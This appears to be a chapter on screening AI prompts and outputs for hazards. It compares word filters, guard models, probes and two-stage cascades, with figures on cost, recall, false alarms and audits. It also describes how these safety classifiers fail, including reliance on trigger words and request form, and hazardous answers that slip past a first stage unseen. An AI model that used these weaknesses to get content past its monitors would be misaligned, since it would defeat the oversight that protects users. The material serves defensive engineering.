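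Some false alarms are easier to fix than others. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model for prompts, separates boundary false positives, which are harmless texts close to a real hazard, such as chemical-safety lessons, from baseline false positives, which are ordinary texts that merely have an alarming word or unusual formatting. It uses different training data against each. A word filter can often correct the baseline kind. "How to kill a Python process" contains "kill", but "Python" and "process" are rare in text about violence, so negative weights for them can offset it. A boundary case may contain no word that offsets the alarming ones. Builders can most easily find both kinds in the log of answers that the filter has wrongly flagged, which can go into the training set as harmless examples.

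### Trigger words in neural classifiers

A classifier that receives the words in order can still rely on trigger words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at the end of a prompt. These activations depend on the whole prompt, including its word order. The safe part of XSTest consists of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as the one about the Python process. The classifiers flagged between 40% and 80% of them.

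Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded these to remove the pattern of a typical malicious request, and the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them in the two collections tested this way. The classifiers had learned the form of a request as well as its alarming words, much as Luo and Gowda's word filter learned "start by" and "here are".

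A naive Bayes classifier using single words or short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%, when its training and test prompts came from the same collections. The activation classifiers were more than 98% accurate in that setting, but they caught only 0% to 43% of malicious prompts from two collections they had not trained on.

The language models could do better than the small classifiers. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of them were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four standard collections, so the information was available but the classifiers had not used it. However, those collections did not include XSTest or the rewritten prompts, so the result does not show that asking the model would prevent these false alarms.

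One way to discourage reliance on trigger words is to use word statistics only where the context agrees with them. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a guard model to judge both the prompt and each word in it. For each word they calculated

|safe uses − unsafe uses| / (safe uses + unsafe uses)

If "kill" were unsafe in 90 training examples and safe in 10, the difference between the counts, divided by their total, would be 0.8. During training, the model receives an extra penalty proportional to this number when it misjudges a word, but only if the word's label in that prompt matches its usual one. In a question about killing a computer process, "kill" is safe, which isn't its usual label, so the extra penalty is zero and the model learns from the context alone. A bag-of-words filter has one weight for "kill" and uses it whether the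 word is safe or unsafe.

### Training on matched pairs

*HaloGuard 1.0* aims to reduce false alarms through its training data. Its developers generated a harmless counterpart for every narrow type of harmful prompt, keeping the subject and as much of the sensitive vocabulary as possible and changing only the intent. They call these paired counterfactuals. Each harmless prompt takes one of nine legitimate angles, including legal, historical, journalistic and clinical. For example, prompts about committing arson and prompts about investigating it can both mention accelerants and ignition points. When both prompts use the same vocabulary, a guard model must rely on some other difference to tell them apart. Both prompts in a pair go into either the training set or the test set, for the same reason that all answers to one prompt should be kept together.

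Matched pairs change a word filter's weights too. Suppose a term occurs in 80 of 100 hazardous answers and in 20 of 9,900 ordinary harmless ones. With add-one smoothing, its naive Bayes weight is 5.9. Adding 100 harmless counterparts, 80 of which contain the term, lowers the weight to 4.4. Training on the pairs alone would reduce the weight to zero, so the filter couldn't use the term even to recognise the subject. The training set therefore needs ordinary answers. In HaloGuard's data, 35% of the prompts are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a hazard, and 17% are ordinary.

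The words that still differ between the hazardous and harmless examples then have more effect on the score. A filter might learn negative weights for "historians", "statute" and "investigators", which would prevent many false alarms on news and history. The same weights would also lower the score of an answer that opens with history and then gives working instructions.

Pairs cannot help a bag-of-words filter to separate a hazardous answer from a counterpart with identical word counts. In logistic regression, two such answers together adjust the weight of term t in proportion to

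(1 − P) · f(nₜ) + (0 − P) · f(nₜ) = (1 − 2P) · f(nₜ)

where P is the filter's probability for both. The adjustment stops only when P is 50%, so the pair pushes both answers towards an even chance. A neural guard model receives the two as different inputs and can learn to give one a high probability and the other a low one.

Across seven collections of prompts, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Those figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the pairs contributed. HaloGuard also classifies only prompts, where the intent of the request matters. For an output filter, useful pairs would contrast an answer that gives working instructions with one that discusses the same subject without them.

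The developers also found that an imbalance between languages causes false alarms. In an early version, they translated only the harmful prompts. The classifier learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. A word filter trained on such data would make the same mistake, because even the most common Chinese words would occur only in hazardous examples and get positive weights. To correct this, the developers translated the harmless counterparts too, so both kinds of prompt appeared in every language.

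## Combining term counts with stronger classifiers

A word filter takes little compute to run, and a guard model handles context better. An operator can use word counts alone, use them to choose which answers to send to a guard model, or run both on every answer.

The table applies these arrangements to the previous section's example of a million answers, 100 of them hazardous. The word filter again has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The guard model's recall of 95% and false-positive rate of 0.1% are made up. The results are averages, calculated as if the two classifiers' errors were independent.

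| Arrangement | Hazardous answers caught | False alarms | Answers the guard model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Guard model alone | 95 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Word counts first, then the guard model | 85.5 | 10 | 10,089 |
| Both on every answer, flagging if either does | 99.5 | 10,989 | 1,000,000 |

A two-stage filter raises few false alarms because it flags a harmless answer only if both classifiers misjudge it. But it catches the fewest hazardous answers, because a miss at either stage lets the answer through.

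The figure of 10 false alarms is too low, because the harmless answers that reach the guard model are full of alarming words, which can mislead neural classifiers too. If the guard model wrongly flagged 5% of these answers instead of 0.1%, there would be about 500 false alarms.

### Cost and delay

Majhi and colleagues measured how long several classifiers took to check a prompt and calculated the cost from Amazon's server prices. A linear classifier using words and bigrams took 3.4 milliseconds per prompt and cost $0.17 per million prompts. Gemma-2B, a small language model retrained as a classifier, took 48.5 milliseconds and cost $13.54. The comparison of arrangements below uses these figures and the 1% escalation rate from the example.

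| Arrangement | Cost per million | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts alone | $0.17 | 3.4 ms | Flags warnings and news, and misses unfamiliar wording |
| Word counts first | $0.31 | 3.4 ms for most answers, 52 ms for the 1% escalated | The guard model never reads what the word filter missed |
| Both on every answer | $13.71 | 48.5 ms if they run side by side | Each classifier's false alarms reach the user |

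Answers are usually longer than prompts, so the real costs would be higher.

A first stage saves money only if it settles enough answers by itself. If the first stage costs c₁ per answer, the second costs c₂, and a share p of answers goes on to the second, the two-stage filter is cheaper than the second stage alone when

c₁ + p · c₂ < c₂, or p < 1 − c₁/c₂

*CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model with a fast and a slow mode, uses the same rule. At the prices above, the linear word filter needs to settle only 1.3% of texts to recover its cost.

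More elaborate word filters can lose this advantage. Majhi and colleagues built their main pipeline around LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, and passed uncertain prompts to Mamba-130M, a small neural network. LightGBM cost less than Mamba ($2.77 against $6.80 per million) but took twice as long (49 milliseconds against 24). The pipeline also used pattern rules to settle some prompts before LightGBM, but it still averaged 33 to 43 milliseconds, so running Mamba on every prompt would have been faster.

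The rule also applies only to a pair of stages. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), which is about choosing a model to answer each query, gives an example with three stages that cost 1, 2 and 100. If the first settles no queries and the second settles 99% of them, the average cost is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Removing the first stage would lower this to 3, but even with that stage the pipeline costs only 4% as much as sending every query to the last stage.

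The share of answers escalated also affects accuracy. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) tested a small neural classifier that passed uncertain cases to a guard model about 50 times its size. On model responses, F1 was 65.0% when the classifier escalated 35% of them and 70.2% when it escalated 58%. Live traffic should need far less escalation than this test set because most of it is plainly harmless.

Escalation can reduce accuracy if the second stage is worse at the task than the first. In *CT0*, the fast mode recognised refusals almost perfectly, and passing its uncertain cases to the slow mode gave a result 14.2 points below the better mode alone.

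### A two-stage filter for training documents

*Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage filter that starts with a word list. The filter screened training documents, not model outputs, because the researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford wanted to train language models that had never learned certain dangerous biology. For safety, they worked with "proxy" knowledge, meaning research related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

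They started with 15,231 scientific papers on proxy subjects. They used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract scientific terms that were unlikely to occur in general text, and then to check whether each term, seen alone, was relevant to biological risk. The researchers also compared how often each term occurred in proxy papers and in general biology papers, and kept it only if a ratio of the two figures reached 0.4, a value they chose by testing several on labelled documents. They say that proxy papers account for at least 40% of the occurrences of each term on the resulting list. But they define the ratio as the proxy figure divided by the general one, so a ratio of 0.4 would mean a share of only 29% (0.4 out of 1.4).

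The final blocklist had 6,178 terms. Many are narrow, but a random sample published with the paper includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". The filter therefore flagged a document only if it had at least two hits. It flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set, or about 35 million.

The second stage was ModernBERT-Large, a small neural classifier that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It read the flagged documents in chunks and rejected a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105. The researchers chose this very low threshold because they preferred removing too much to missing something. In the data for the last phase of training, the blocklist flagged 9.36% of documents and ModernBERT rejected about half of those, or 4.96% of the total. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have rejected 2.02%.

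Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Llama models used two thirds of that to extract terms and prepare labelled data. Running ModernBERT took only about 0.25% as much computation as training. Running it on every document, with the same average computation per document, would have taken about 2.9%, so the blocklist cut ModernBERT's computation by a factor of roughly 12. The blocklist itself ran on ordinary processors and used too little computation for the researchers to count.

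On a test set of 22,666 documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. The paper does not give the number of mistakes, but the percentages and the size of the test set imply about 190 misses among 9,782 proxy documents and 6,860 false alarms among 12,884 others, a false-positive rate of about 53%. That rate is tolerable for a first stage on general web text, where few documents are about biology, but a biology tutoring service using a similar list might escalate half its answers.

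Three quarters of the proxy documents in the test were papers that a smaller Llama model had rewritten as lectures, exams or news-style articles to make the examples more varied. Even if all 190 misses were rewrites, the blocklist would have caught 97% of the rewritten documents, which suggests that changing the genre left the blocklisted terms in place. However, the rewriting model had no instruction to replace those terms, and a long document has far more chances than a 100-word chatbot answer to contain two of the 6,178 terms.

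A second test added 7,664 web documents that Llama had labelled. The researchers had taken these from documents the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not miss any of them. The number of misses stayed at about 190, and recall rose slightly to 98.21%. Nearly all of the 6,637 added harmless documents were false alarms, which lowered precision to 44.02%. Neither test can measure how much proxy material remained in the 375 million documents that the blocklist passed.

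On tests of proxy knowledge, where guessing scores about 25%, the model trained on unfiltered data averaged 39.7%. Removing everything the blocklist flagged lowered this to 29.9%, and using both stages throughout lowered it to 30.5%. The average on general knowledge was 56.0% without filtering, 55.5% with the blocklist alone and 57.4% with both stages. These results suggest, though only indirectly, that letting ModernBERT restore some of the flagged documents kept useful material with little loss of safety.

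### First-stage misses are final

If R₁ is the recall of the first stage and R₂ is the recall of the second on the hazardous answers it receives, the recall of the whole filter is

R = R₁ · R₂

If the first stage catches 98% of hazardous text and the second, a guard model, catches 95% of the hazardous text it receives, overall recall is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931. A perfect guard model would raise it only to 98%. If users move to subjects with unfamiliar vocabulary and the first stage's recall, R₁, falls to 80%, overall recall falls to 76%, and even a perfect guard model could raise it only to 80%. The keyword-holdout results described earlier suggest that a drop like this is realistic.

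Majhi and colleagues tested a pipeline that passed a prompt to Mamba only when LightGBM's estimated probability of an attack was between 35% and 65%. On 3,196 attacks from sources absent from the training data, the word-based stages classified 2,307, or 72.2%, as harmless. Majhi and colleagues describe all of these as confident errors that bypassed Mamba, but Mamba caught 397 of them, so some must have reached it. The remaining 1,910 attacks got through, nearly all of them probably because they never reached Mamba.

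The pipeline's F1 was 0.573, compared with 0.981 for Mamba alone. However, 97% of the test prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.985. Mamba's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. Still, it caught 97.5% of the attacks, while the pipeline caught only about 40%.

Escalating only uncertain cases does not solve this, because a word filter's score can look confident when the filter has found no familiar words. The French version of answer A scored −1 for that reason, the same as a bread recipe. With a narrower escalation band of 45% to 55%, the pipeline's F1 was even lower, at 0.478.

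An early stage can also make false alarms final if it is allowed to block. On familiar prompts, LightGBM alone had an F1 of 0.968, but putting the pattern rules in front of it lowered this to 0.909, probably because the rules blocked harmless prompts before they reached LightGBM. A first stage that can only pass prompts or escalate them avoids this problem.

### Auditing the answers that passed

An operator can look for first-stage misses by checking a random sample of the answers the filter passed. The operator must draw this sample without using the filter's scores, since the worst misses may have the lowest scores.

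Finding no hazardous answers in a small sample is weak evidence that the filter passes few of them. If a share q of the passed answers is hazardous, a random sample of n contains none with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For n = 3,000 and q = 0.1%, this probability is about 5%. An audit of 3,000 answers that finds nothing hazardous is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%, or 1,000 hazardous answers per million. In general, the 95% upper limit on q after finding none is about 3/n.

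In the million-answer example, only 100 answers are hazardous. An audit of 3,000 answers would find no misses about 74% of the time, even if the filter never flagged anything. Ruling out more than 10 misses per million would require auditing about 300,000 answers and finding no misses.

People cannot read that many texts, but a guard model can. At the price Majhi and colleagues give for Gemma-2B, checking 300,000 texts would cost about $4. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the model would flag about 300 harmless answers for people to review. The audit can run overnight, so it delays no one. It will still miss hazardous answers that the guard model also fails to detect, so people should read a smaller random sample directly.

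Small audits are better at detecting sudden failures. If a new subject became popular and 0.5% of passed answers were hazardous, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 hazardous answers. The operator could then add terms from those answers to the filter or temporarily send every answer on that subject to the guard model.

### Answers that are still being written

A word filter can update its score after every word with almost no delay, but a guard model takes longer, so the operator has to decide how often to run it. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking only complete answers delays them, while checking every token leads to unstable decisions and frequent false alarms, because a fragment has little meaning by itself. SentGuard checks each completed sentence while the AI model writes the next one, and releases only text that has passed.

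Some guard models judge each token as it is generated. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels each one as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes a guard model trained instead to estimate how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. Its training targets came from generating many possible continuations of unfinished texts and measuring how harmful those were. On a test of unsafe responses, this model intervened on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%, compared with 89.9% and 7.9% for a Qwen3Guard model.

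In a two-stage filter, the word filter can score the answer as it is generated and call the guard model when a window's score passes the threshold. Pausing the text until the guard model decides is usually acceptable, because it affects few answers. The operator also needs a rule for when to call the guard model again. If the filter scores the whole answer and the score stays above the threshold after the guard model has cleared the first 100 words, the filter could call the guard model after every new word, which would undo most of the saving in computation. The filter could instead wait for another 50 words or a further rise in the score.

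Running both classifiers throughout the answer avoids first-stage misses, but every check is another chance of a false alarm. The guard model also has to keep up with the AI model, or the user will wait at each check.

### What developers run in 2026

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that used one neural classifier to check prompts and another to check the output as the model wrote it. Both learned from synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, called a constitution. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this system needed 23.7% more compute and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

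Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its successors, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the output together with the prompt. This was more accurate but needed 50% more computation. They then added a first-stage classifier, about a third of the size, which passed about 10% of traffic on to the exchange classifier.

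In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers that the AI model computes internally as it writes. A word filter's score is also a weighted sum, but the probe's inputs depend on context and word order. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

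| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The figures for the final version come from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, during which the system recorded its decisions without acting on them. Only 0.05% of all traffic ended in a refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated. Anthropic calls the refusal rate an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the two preceding designs in the table refused slightly less than the final one. The clearer improvement is in computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of that needed to run the AI model.

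OpenAI also uses several layers, which it lists as the model's trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model's resistance to misuse with the production classifiers switched off, so the scores from these tests measure only one layer. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI description of a two-tier filter whose first tier is a fast classifier that checks whether the content concerns biology. A summary by the security company NeuralTrust describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6, in which a second model checks whether flagged content breaks the rules. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and can pause the output during a further check.

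Word counts are best at recognising topics, so a word filter could in principle serve as that first tier. But both companies describe their first stages as trained classifiers, not word lists.

When the biology classifier for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flags a request or an output, the service switches to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, rather than refusing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, describes two configurations of one model, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the one for general use.

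### Whether to keep the word filter

The main reason for putting a word filter first used to be that it needs little computation, but probes have weakened that argument. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe adds so little computation because the AI model has already computed its inputs. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, a weakness it shares with word filters.

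Using a probe requires access to the AI model's internal activations. A company that rents a model through an online service normally receives only the text, so a word filter may still be the first stage that needs the least computation. The same may be true for a large collection of existing documents that no model has yet processed, such as the training data in *Deep Ignorance*.

A word filter may add little to a good neural classifier. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested this at Anthropic on training documents about weapons. They compiled a list of hazardous names and scored each document by how densely those names occurred. Adding the list to a neural classifier did not consistently improve the balance between removing dangerous knowledge and keeping useful science. They suggest the classifier already caught most documents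 containing the names, and they dropped the list.

Chen and colleagues also found that a second stage may not help. A large language model following written instructions had the best F1 on synthetic test documents, 0.96 against 0.94 for the small classifier they eventually chose. But when they used the two in sequence to filter real training data, the resulting model showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filtering. They think this happened because the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

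Majhi and colleagues found that a word-based classifier and Mamba shared only 23% of their errors on familiar prompts, so combining them could let each correct many of the other's mistakes. Whether a word filter adds anything depends on the neural classifier and the text. An operator can find out by counting the hazardous answers in a test set that only the word filter catches.

Traceability is a more certain advantage, although in a two-stage filter the matching terms explain only why the first stage sent the answer to the guard model, not why the guard model blocked it.

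Word lists are also quick to change. Retraining Fable 5's classifier took weeks, while an operator can add a newly reported product name to a list in minutes. Haste can lead to errors like ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer", but a new term that only escalates answers to the guard model does much less damage than one that blocks them. Before adding a term, the operator can search the previous day's answers for it to estimate how many more the guard model would have to check.

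A word filter is probably most useful as an extra reason to escalate an answer. If a probe or small classifier already screens every answer, the word filter can run alongside it, and the guard model can check anything that either one flags. Adding the filter this way can only increase the number of hazardous answers that reach the guard model, though the guard model will have somewhat more to check. If the word filter is the only gate, the hazardous answers it misses never reach the guard model.
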